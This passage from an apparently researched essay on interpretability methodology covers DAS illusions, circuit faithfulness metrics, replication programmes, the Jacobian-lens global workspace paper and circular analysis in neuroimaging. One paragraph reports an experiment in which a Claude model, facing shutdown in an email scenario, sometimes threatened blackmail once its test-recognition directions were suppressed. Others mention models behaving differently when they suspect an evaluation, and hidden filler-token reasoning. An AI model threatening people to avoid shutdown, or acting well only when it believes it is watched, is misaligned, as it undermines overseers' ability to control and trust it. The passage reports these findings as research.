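| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues accepted that direction as faithful. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. This result is the hardest to explain away because the effect evidently doesn't require the layer to have learned anything.

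Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Some of them later wrote AxBench. Wu and colleagues argued that the test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches again, can reject a good direction. Their example is a small network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It turns an input *x* into three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues regard (0, 0, 1) as an obviously faithful direction. Patching along it from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only to 1.8, an 80% smaller effect.

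This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say that it would make the loss larger, when here it makes the loss smaller. The example still doesn't vindicate the test, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. This network has a single output, so every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder, (0, 2, 1). GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the remainders can differ there, and the two DAS directions did get different results.

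Wu and colleagues also disputed the measure. They considered a direction that switches 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. A 50% reduction in the logit difference can also be trivial, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but GPT-2 started with an average difference of 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change even if the model still gives the same answer.

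Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, was stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. It may only have learned to produce one particular answer. The objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

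When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment, their directions switched about 70% of the answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. The two teams therefore agreed on the measurements but not on how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues wrote that a well-supported case would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues had considered a similar reading, in which the MLP contains two real routes that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely because, by their argument, almost any MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit should have a misleading direction, and it would be surprising if every such layer contained a hidden pair of cancelling routes.

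### Comparing a part with the whole

In the two-number example, the cancelling route runs along (1, −1)/√2, and patching along it moves the output to −2. The two perpendicular directions have effects of 2 and −2, and copying the whole activation has an effect of 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

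The network limits how large this excess can be, and how much of it a method like DAS picks up depends on the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions for the sentiment of film reviews in the last state before the output. Across six small models, a single direction changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as copying the whole state did. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

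Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to that of patching any learned part, and they released software, OwnEffect, that computes both. They use whole-state patching as the reference for what the network itself produces. Several benchmarks already included it, but ranked it alongside the other methods, so a method that exceeded it was ranked higher.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's check misses some of what Makelov and colleagues would call illusions. In the three-number network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so the check finds no excess. In GPT-2, both DAS directions have a larger effect than the whole activation, including the one in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues had validated (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the check measures the size of an effect but does not determine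 whether the excess is an illusion or latent structure. Researchers on both sides can therefore report the number without first agreeing on what to call it.

### How faithful is a circuit?

Researchers usually support the claim that they have found a circuit with a faithfulness score. They disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the logit difference on the IOI task is 3.5 for the full model and 3.05 for the circuit alone, the circuit is 87% faithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues compared two automatic methods for finding circuits. Both produced circuits that overlapped heavily with ones found by hand, but one method's circuits were less faithful. They concluded that researchers comparing circuits should measure faithfulness rather than overlap.

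The score depends on how a researcher disables parts of the circuit, because the rest of the circuit still needs some input from them. The researcher can set the disabled parts' activations to zero, replace them with an average over many prompts, or take them from an altered prompt. For example, to test whether a model predicts a later end year for a war that began in 1973, the researcher might take the activations from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973.

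Zhang and Nanda examined methodological choices in activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Lan and colleagues cite them for the finding that the choice of altered prompt can change the outcome, and turn this into a guideline to try several kinds of prompt and report how the results vary. In 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz described the normalised logit difference as standard, citing Zhang and Nanda along with a later guide. Published advice seems to have helped make this metric a convention.

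In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues reimplemented the tests of three published circuits, including the IOI circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. They explain in a forum post of the same title that this figure combined prompts naming Mary before John with prompts naming John before Mary, and that the circuit scored consistently higher on one kind than the other. The original researchers had also replaced the disabled activations with averages over a set of prompts. The score rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and they had to use only about four to reproduce the 87%. They suspected that averaging over so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while averaging over more only removes information.

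In this case the critique makes the circuit look better, because a cleaner average raises its score. However, a higher score does not always mean the circuit is more accurate. Miller and colleagues also found that a circuit can score above 100% by recovering more than the full model's logit difference. Such a circuit omits parts of the network that work against the answer, so it does not accurately copy the full model.

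*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, lists Miller and colleagues among the studies that use faithfulness. It reports faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also checked that the score slowly approached 1 as they added more features to the circuit. Still, a score of 0.07 means that the circuit accounts for little of the behaviour, and the study based its account of the mechanism on such circuits. There was no agreed threshold for rejecting a circuit because of its score.

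### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with tests that a circuit can fail:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
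- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits built into a network by hand and four found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
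| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the war example) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring (completing a code comment) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

(The caption in the paper explains the symbols the other way round, but the running text supports this reading.)

The hand-built circuits show that a circuit can pass, so the failures are informative, but they don't mean that the published circuits are worthless. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared the circuits' faithfulness with that of random circuits and concluded that the published ones were far from random. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

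Passing any of the three tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data give no significant evidence against it. A circuit therefore passes more easily when the researcher uses less data. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit beats the model, not by how much, so a circuit would pass if it were far too confident on half of the inputs and not nearly confident enough on the other half, but would fail if it were always slightly worse than the model.

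The tests also share a problem with the score they were meant to improve on. Running a circuit requires choosing what replaces the disabled activations in the rest of the network, so each result applies only to that choice. Taking Miller and colleagues seriously would mean repeating the tests with several replacements.

Other researchers can still use the tests from Shi and colleagues, who released a software package, *circuitry*. The tests need only a circuit, a task and a way of scoring it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes them as the closest existing version of the statistical testing it recommends for the whole field.

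### Two accounts of group multiplication

The last dispute concerns small networks with few enough possible inputs for researchers to check them all. The symmetric group *S*₅ consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and must output the rearrangement *ab*, which has the same effect as doing *b* and then *a*. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

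In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks do this in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to every rearrangement *g* so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements:

ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*)

On this account, the network learns such matrices, in particular "irreducible" ones, which cannot be split into smaller representations. It then multiplies them and picks the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product.

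Stander and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the network sorts rearrangements into cosets, both for *S*₅ and for *S*₆, the corresponding group for six objects. All the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3, for example, form a coset. If *b* moves object 1 to place 3, and *a* moves whatever is in place 3 to place 2, then *ab* moves object 1 to place 2. With enough facts of this kind, the network can identify *ab* without multiplying any matrices.

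Lan and colleagues open their paper with these two conflicting studies. A third team, whose lead author is a different Wu, later reconciled them within one framework.

Both descriptions could fit, because a researcher could describe the same numbers in a network as parts of a matrix or as a list of cosets. For example, a rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if object *j* moves to place *i*, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other, so the matrices form a representation. But each entry also shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset.

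Observing the numbers cannot show which description matches what the network does with them. Stander and colleagues similarly point out that several theories can fit the same observations, and that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. They had every input available, a small network and well-understood mathematics, and nobody has these advantages with a large language model. If two careful teams could disagree under these conditions, a single persuasive account of a circuit in a large model deserves less confidence than it often gets.

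Work on the problem has continued without a clear resolution. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses mathematically whether networks discover irreducible representations for any finite group during training.

### When a critique becomes a test

The attention dispute produced four tests with public code, and the equal-weights baseline requires only one more training run. Yet the two surveys cite the exchange as a reason for caution. One likely reason is that the tests suited a design that was going out of use. The classifiers had one attention layer, and people read its weights as an explanation. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, and it is unclear which weights a researcher should make equal or what the result would mean.

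Makelov and colleagues' test was hard to transfer for a different reason. It requires the researcher to know which part of a direction is disconnected from the output. In an MLP, the researcher can work this out from the weights. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no part that all later components ignore, so they counted only what three attention heads read. They knew about those heads from the earlier study of the IOI circuit, but a researcher working on a new task would have to find the circuit first. Comparing a learned direction with the whole state takes only a few extra runs of the network per pair of inputs and requires no theory of how the network does the task.

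The two critiques of circuits differ in the same way. Shi and colleagues gave researchers a procedure they could run on a circuit they already had. The main lesson from Miller and colleagues is that the details of ablation can change the score, so researchers know to be careful but not when they have been careful enough. The group multiplication dispute produced the most general advice and the least reusable procedure, since resolving it took a third team and mathematics specific to groups. Lan and colleagues cite the dispute mainly to argue for organising reviews after publication.

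These four disputes are not a representative sample, because we know of them through a published response or follow-up. Critiques that everyone ignored, or that researchers accepted without argument, would be missing. Researchers may also not adopt a test even when it is usable. Tanyel and Ayvaz published theirs in November 2026, and it is too soon to know whether developers of new methods will report a comparison that can only make their results look smaller.

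## Who replicates interpretability results and what they find

Several of the disputes over attention, patching and circuits began when someone tried to repeat a published experiment. Miller and colleagues, for example, reimplemented the test of the IOI circuit and learned how much the circuit's score depends on the number of prompts. Few researchers have a reason to do such work. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, a post by the replication group Second Look Research, explains that replication earns little credit and is unlikely to become a full publication, so the most able people usually have better things to do.

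### Rerunning and reimplementing

The easiest check is to rerun the original code. If the numbers differ, the code may not match the paper, or the result may depend on chance, as it did with INLP's random starting values. Rerunning the code also repeats any mistakes in it, so getting the same numbers does not show that the code is correct. Writing new code from the paper's description takes longer, but it can expose such mistakes and any steps missing from the description. A replicator who also changes the model learns whether the claim holds more widely, but a failure then has more possible causes.

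Even the simpler check can be hard. During its first summer, Second Look found papers with incomplete code, papers whose code used different settings from those reported, and papers with no public code. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering.

Second Look grew out of a complaint in *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, where Zephaniah Roe of the University of Chicago reported trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. Roe had found one popular paper to be "mostly false", with good-looking statistics that came from a very specific evaluation setup. Roe declined to name the paper, so readers could not check the accusation. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could judge how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would pay a small team to check most of the important papers.

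Among other forum members, one said they would probably give at least $100,000 to a competent replication group. Another worried that replicators would confuse false results with fragile ones, which are real but depend on know-how that the authors didn't write down. A third offered $250 for a good-faith attempt to replicate the unnamed paper and another $250 if it failed to replicate. A failed replication would therefore pay twice as much as a successful one, which gives the replicator less reason to keep looking for mistakes in the new code.

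Roe later warned against this kind of incentive in *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications*, arguing that a team with a mandate to find papers that don't replicate will find them. Roe planned to implement each paper from scratch exactly as written, check whether the results replicated, and then look for anything odd. If they didn't replicate, the team would contact the authors, and if the two sides still disagreed, it would publish the authors' comment with its own report. Roe expected most papers to hold up with at most two very minor problems, a much milder view than the original complaint. When a reader asked for a paper that had misled the field because nobody had replicated it early, Roe cited only one, on adversarial training, whose authors had already admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading.

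The pilot ran at the University of Chicago in the summer of 2026. XLab, the university lab that hosts the programme, planned for seven fellows to replicate 10 to 15 high-profile papers in ten weeks, according to its job advert *Second Look Program Lead*. Roe describes the targets as "load-bearing" papers, meaning that other work depends on them.

Many of the most interesting early results came from running old experiments on newer models. Google's results on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the original study. Second Look also wants to keep tracking whether models can use meaningless filler words to do extra hidden reasoning. Once a replication exists, adding a new model takes little work, and a full rerun costs between nothing and about $5,000. The group planned to have a part-time undergraduate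 do this in the autumn.

These two examples don't require access to a model's activations, but most interpretability experiments do. Because the companies with the strongest models don't release their weights, a programme of reruns on each new commercial model would mostly cover behaviour. Another problem, which a reader of the post pointed out, is that new models may have been trained on the original paper. In a well-known experiment on whether models fake good behaviour, newer models responded with suspicion to the fictional scenario because they had been trained on descriptions of it. A different result on a new model may therefore show only that its training data included the test.

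The Echo Prize pays people to replicate AI safety results, and it started with students because they cost less. The prize makes it more worthwhile for them to spend a few weeks on somebody else's experiment, but it doesn't give them access to closed models.

### The global workspace paper

The checks on one 2026 interpretability paper illustrate these difficulties. On 6 July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes run without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar, a small set of internal representations that the model can report, control and reason with, while most of its processing happens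 outside them. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

They find these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If a researcher nudges the activation *h* at one word in layer ℓ, the network's final activations shift slightly at that word, *t*, and at every later one, *t′*. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates the nudge to the shifts. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts:

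*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the network's output step gives a score for every word in the network's vocabulary. The top words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For instance, "basketball" might score highly at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" even though the text has not mentioned a sport. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from what the model is doing with the concept in a particular text. Each vocabulary word gets one direction per layer, and the J-space consists of the activations that researchers can build by adding a few of these directions.

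The main experiments swap one direction for another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the J-lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space contents reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing but left grammar and simple factual recall mostly intact.

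Anthropic released code for the core methods, a public demonstration on open models and three invited commentaries. That is more than many companies release with their papers, but Anthropic didn't release Claude's weights, so nobody outside the company can rerun the main experiments. Outside checks have to use other models. If an experiment fails on one of them, readers can't easily tell whether the claim about Claude was wrong or the other model works differently.

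### A replication inside a review

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had received an advance draft of the paper from Anthropic. Nanda and two researchers in a mentoring programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China. They used 25 texts of 128 tokens each, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten texts work almost as well as 1,000. Building a J-lens for a far larger Qwen model took four texts and about an hour on eight high-end processors.

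They had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer. They compared the J-lens with several baselines. One was the logit lens, an older method that applies the network's output step directly to a middle layer. Another was swapping the answer word instead of the intermediate one. The table summarises their results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
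| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Distinct band of workspace layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Facts that take two steps | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
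| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concluded that the core claims had replicated, which is a generous summary. Nanda had found the multi-step reasoning experiments the most convincing part of the original paper, and named two-step facts, rhymes and arithmetic among the examples. Two of those failed on Qwen and the third was ambiguous. The language experiments replicated well, but Nanda had called the original versions only "mildly interesting" and listed ways they might be spurious.

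For two-step facts, a swap that changes the answer may not be enough to show that the model used an intermediate step. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the information that the answer should be a capital, and reach "Paris" without an intermediate step. Swapping the France direction could change the answer in both cases, because the directions for France and Paris overlap.

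Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against the second account. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, which is hard to explain if both swaps act on the same Frenchness. In Qwen, swapping the capital worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. That may well be right, but then the test couldn't distinguish the two accounts, so it isn't evidence that Qwen reasons in two steps.

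The association test raises a smaller problem. Its score was low, which Nanda attributed to a dataset that accepted only one correct answer per question. When the team checked examples by hand, they saw relevant words ranked well above others. The explanation is reasonable, but the team reached it after seeing the score. If they had decided beforehand what would count as a success, readers would not have to rely on their judgement. Nanda also acknowledges that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to the replicators' mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. A short replication like this can more easily show that an effect exists in a second model than that it is absent.

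### What Nanda doubted

Nanda split the paper into four claims: that models have a space where they store intermediate results, that the J-lens is a good way to find it, that the lens is useful in practice, and that the space resembles a global workspace. Nanda accepted the first two, was "somewhat persuaded" of the third and gave no firm opinion on the fourth. As part of the evidence for the first claim, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept directions without the J-lens, using differences between average activations. The same bands of layers stood out, which makes it less likely that the lens itself produced the pattern.

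The J-lens improved on its simplest competitor, the logit lens, by less than its prominence in the paper might suggest. In the paper's own tests, versions that count only the effect on the current word were slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later words. According to Nanda, the authors report that even these restricted versions look better by eye in earlier layers, which the tests did not capture.

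Nanda was more doubtful about experiments in which the model writes at length. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of a plan to shut it down and could blackmail the executive responsible. It never does, but its J-space contains "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed directions like these, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic took this as a sign that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test. Nanda pointed out that the change could also come from the text the model writes, because suppressing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model has already written affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the model had refrained from blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. A simple baseline would help separate the two explanations.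 Researchers could forbid the words in the output, leave the activations alone, and measure how much the behaviour changes.

Nanda recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but expects it to miss things and produce false positives. In the paper's tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings and worse in others. These comparisons relied on another interpretability method for some of the reference answers, and Nanda wasn't sure those answers were right.

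The team also made a new finding about the Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that stand for whole phrases. Four of them, including one for "what does it mean", tended to appear in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against these tokens' directions made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, Qwen normally noticed the joke, but with steering it listed the benefits of eggs. The evidence is preliminary. The team chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent in them, used two for each kind of task, and found that removing the directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect. Steering can also simply damage a model, though the team measured only answers that stayed coherent and on topic.

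Nanda treats the discovery as a sign that the J-space is worth studying. It also shows how replication can benefit the replicator. A researcher who gets a method working on a new model may find something publishable there, which is more than most replicators can expect. But the prospect of a new finding also draws effort away from the failed experiments, which need the most work before anyone can interpret them.

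### Later tests on open models

Later studies used the lens on more models, and some used stricter controls. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested role-filler binding, or keeping track of which thing plays which role, such as who chased whom. For each input, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open Google model. They had preregistered that an effect above 0.05 would count as a sign that the directions were causally involved. The deficit at the word naming the entity was 0.284, and nearly all of it (0.275) was specific to binding.

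As in amnesic probing, they also removed random subspaces of matching size, which caused a smaller deficit. They repeated the test with a J-lens from a different release and with a variant called the R-lens, and got deficits of 0.334 and 0.297, so the result evidently doesn't depend on the details of one lens. But the three lenses are closely related and might share a flaw. Directions from an unrelated method, such as the differences between averages that Gurnee and colleagues used, would be a more independent check.

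*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It analyses which directions the lens should favour and tests these predictions on open models, using text that was not used to build the lens. J-lens directions had more lasting effects than random directions in every model. But random directions are a weak comparison, because the lens selects directions for their effect on later activations. The study also tested principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. These had surprisingly large effects on the size of later activations and, after the first five directions, matched the J-lens on Qwen3-14B. The J-lens kept a clearer advantage in how consistent its effects were across positions and texts. A comparison with random directions alone would not have shown which of the J-lens's advantages were distinctive.

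The clearest negative result comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which ran many of the original tests on networks that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a task can bring information into Claude's J-space that would otherwise stay outside it. In the looped models, asking for a concept had no such effect. Requested concepts scored no better than matched foils, with a difference of at most 0.01 in every model, and the score was the same to three decimal places whether or not the researchers asked. The matched foils make this result much more informative than Nanda's failures on rhymes and arithmetic, because a concept that ranks highly for some other reason should have a foil that ranks highly too.

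Still, the result is about looped models, which differ from Claude in size and training as well as design, and the study can't show which difference matters. Replications on Qwen, Gemma and looped networks suggest that the J-lens finds directions with real effects in several models. They give much weaker evidence that models other than Claude have all the workspace properties together, the combination that distinguishes a workspace from a collection of useful directions.

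### Reviewers whom the authors choose

The other two commentaries came from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, and from four philosophers and researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. Inviting them visibly affected the paper. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the researchers were still changing the paper. They marked the passages of their commentary that discuss results added after their first draft.

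One of Dehaene and Naccache's objections was that the draft had not shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space, similar to what neuroscientists call ignition. In the human brain, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden, widespread response, whereas a slightly weaker one fades away. Dehaene and Naccache proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength and looking for a threshold. Anthropic then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which early layers represented the ambiguity but later layers quickly settled on one reading.

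Dehaene and Naccache also thought that a capacity of about 25 concepts was high for a workspace, because people can hold only three or four items in working memory. A new analysis found that many of the active words grouped into about six coherent ideas. Another found that holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache accepted these results as signs of limited capacity, but not as proof that the limit resembles the human one. Nanda likewise credits the authors with follow-up experiments testing whether related words, such as France and Paris, explained the two-step results.

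Readers can see what each commentator doubted and what changed in response. Journal reviewers can also ask for new experiments, but they rarely publish signed reports alongside the paper with a replication attached. Early access also let Nanda's team finish a replication by the time the paper came out, before other researchers built on it.

A weakness of invited commentary is that it depends on who is invited. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that inspired the paper. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" because it gives their own hypothesis a form that researchers can test in a machine. They are the best people to judge whether the analogy holds, but they also have an interest in its holding. Nanda already suspected that models had such a space and admits that he needed less evidence as a result. Both commentaries contain substantive criticism, and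 the third has sections on the limitations of the J-space and on reasons to doubt that it implies experience. But neither Nanda nor the two neuroscientists started out thinking that the central finding was probably an artefact, and a reviewer who did might have spent longer on the failed replications.

Invited reviewers also can't stop publication, and the authors decide which of the reviewers' requests to meet. Lan and colleagues propose that someone else organise reviews after publication, which could at least take the choice of reviewer away from the authors.

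Uninvited critics can raise points that invited commentators may find awkward. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that hints of AI consciousness help a company recruit talented staff and encourage customers to grow attached to its product, even if the people making the claims are sincere. This gives readers a reason to separate the experiments from the language of consciousness around them, as Nanda did by treating the workspace analogy as a separate claim and the least interesting of the four. The argument has no bearing on whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Claude's answer.

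### Checking by machine

AI agents could make replication take so little effort that incentives matter less. Nanda's team gave a coding agent the global workspace paper, and the agent reproduced the method "pretty well". The team advises others who do this to read some of the output themselves and check that the test questions suit the model, because an agent can write a program that runs but measures the wrong thing.

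Other researchers have built agents to check interpretability research. MechEvalAgent, from February 2026, agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 further problems. Mechanist followed in August and targeted 16 papers. The agreement figure measures how often an agent judges research as people do. High agreement is useful for saving people time, but the agent and the people could both be wrong. The figure also doesn't cover the 51 further problems, which have no human verdicts to compare against, so someone has to examine each one.

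An agent that works from a paper's description may also repeat the paper's mistakes. If it tested the IOI circuit the same way the original researchers did, it could confirm the published score and miss the problem that Miller and colleagues found. Several agents built on the same language model might make the same choice, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. Agents may be more useful if people ask them to vary the experiment. Running a circuit test with many prompt sets and several kinds of ablation is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it overnight and report the whole range of scores.

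## Neuroimaging's reforms against circular analysis

A coding agent can run many versions of an experiment, but this helps only if the researcher reports all the results. A researcher who reports only the version with the best score has partly selected for luck. Brain-imaging researchers call this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means selecting data by some criterion and then testing the effect on the same data. They have argued about it publicly since 2009, and some have later checked how well their colleagues follow the resulting advice.

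Interpretability researchers took their probes from neuroimaging. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to brain-decoding studies from 2003 onwards. Several groups adapted it to artificial networks around 2016. John Hewitt had also co-written the paper on control tasks in 2019. Neuroscientists already called one weakness of powerful probes "decoding from the retina". A strong enough classifier could identify objects from the signals in a person's retina, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. Pimentel and colleagues used the data-processing inequality to make the same argument about BERT.

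Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing a probe to suit the research question. They note that neuroscientists use both decoders, which predict a property from activity, and encoders, which predict activity from a property. A decoder shows whether part of speech can be recovered from a layer, while an encoder shows how much of the layer's activity can be explained by part of speech. Their advice does not cover circular analysis, which can affect any probing study that picks a layer or feature by its score.

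### How selection turns noise into an effect

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, a rough indicator of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Suppose a researcher scans 16 people and looks for voxels whose activity correlates with anxiety. There are 10,000 voxels, and none has any real connection with anxiety. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 voxels will pass by chance. To pass, a correlation must be large:

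*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2) = 4.14 / √(17.1 + 14) ≈ 0.74

Here *n* is the number of people, and *t* = 4.14 is the test value that corresponds to *p* = 0.001. Each of the ten voxels therefore has a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative. If the researcher scanned 16 new people, the correlations in the same ten voxels would average zero.

The researcher could make two mistakes here. Reporting the ten voxels as discoveries would ignore multiple comparisons, and a stricter threshold would remove most of them. Reporting 0.74 as the strength of the relationship would be circular, and a stricter threshold would make this worse because only larger correlations would pass.

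The same thing can happen with sparse autoencoders. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 independent features, and a researcher looks for one that separates 50 positive film reviews from 50 negative ones. If every feature classifies at chance, each gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The best of the 16,000 will score roughly 70%, about four standard deviations above average, and about 28 features will score at least 65%. On 100 new reviews, the best feature's expected score is 50%.

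Real features overlap, which lowers the number of independent guesses. More test examples also help, since with 10,000 reviews the best guesser would score only about 52%. The safest remedy is to select on one set of texts and test on another, as the AxBench team did when it chose SAE features. Makelov and colleagues did not do this in their factual-recall experiment.

### The critiques of 2009

The broadest survey, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, covered all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), they found at least one result that was not independent of how the researchers had selected the data. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not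 depend on the circular analysis and the distortion might be small.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the bias from circular analysis could be with data from an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to pick voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. They repeated the analysis on random numbers. The table shows how often the classifier was right, where guessing would give 50%.

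| Data | What the classifier decodes | Voxels picked with all the data | Voxels picked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | Kind of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Real scans | Which judgement the person was making | Above 90% | Chance |
| Random numbers | Either | Above 90% | Chance |

The data were split into training and test halves too late, after voxels had been selected using all the data. Some voxels had passed the selection because they happened to behave consistently in both halves, so the test half was no longer independent. This circularity exaggerated one real effect and produced a spurious one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published study in their field that had tested a classifier on its own training data. Neuroscientists had learned to avoid that mistake, but they were making a similar one a step earlier, when they chose the voxels.

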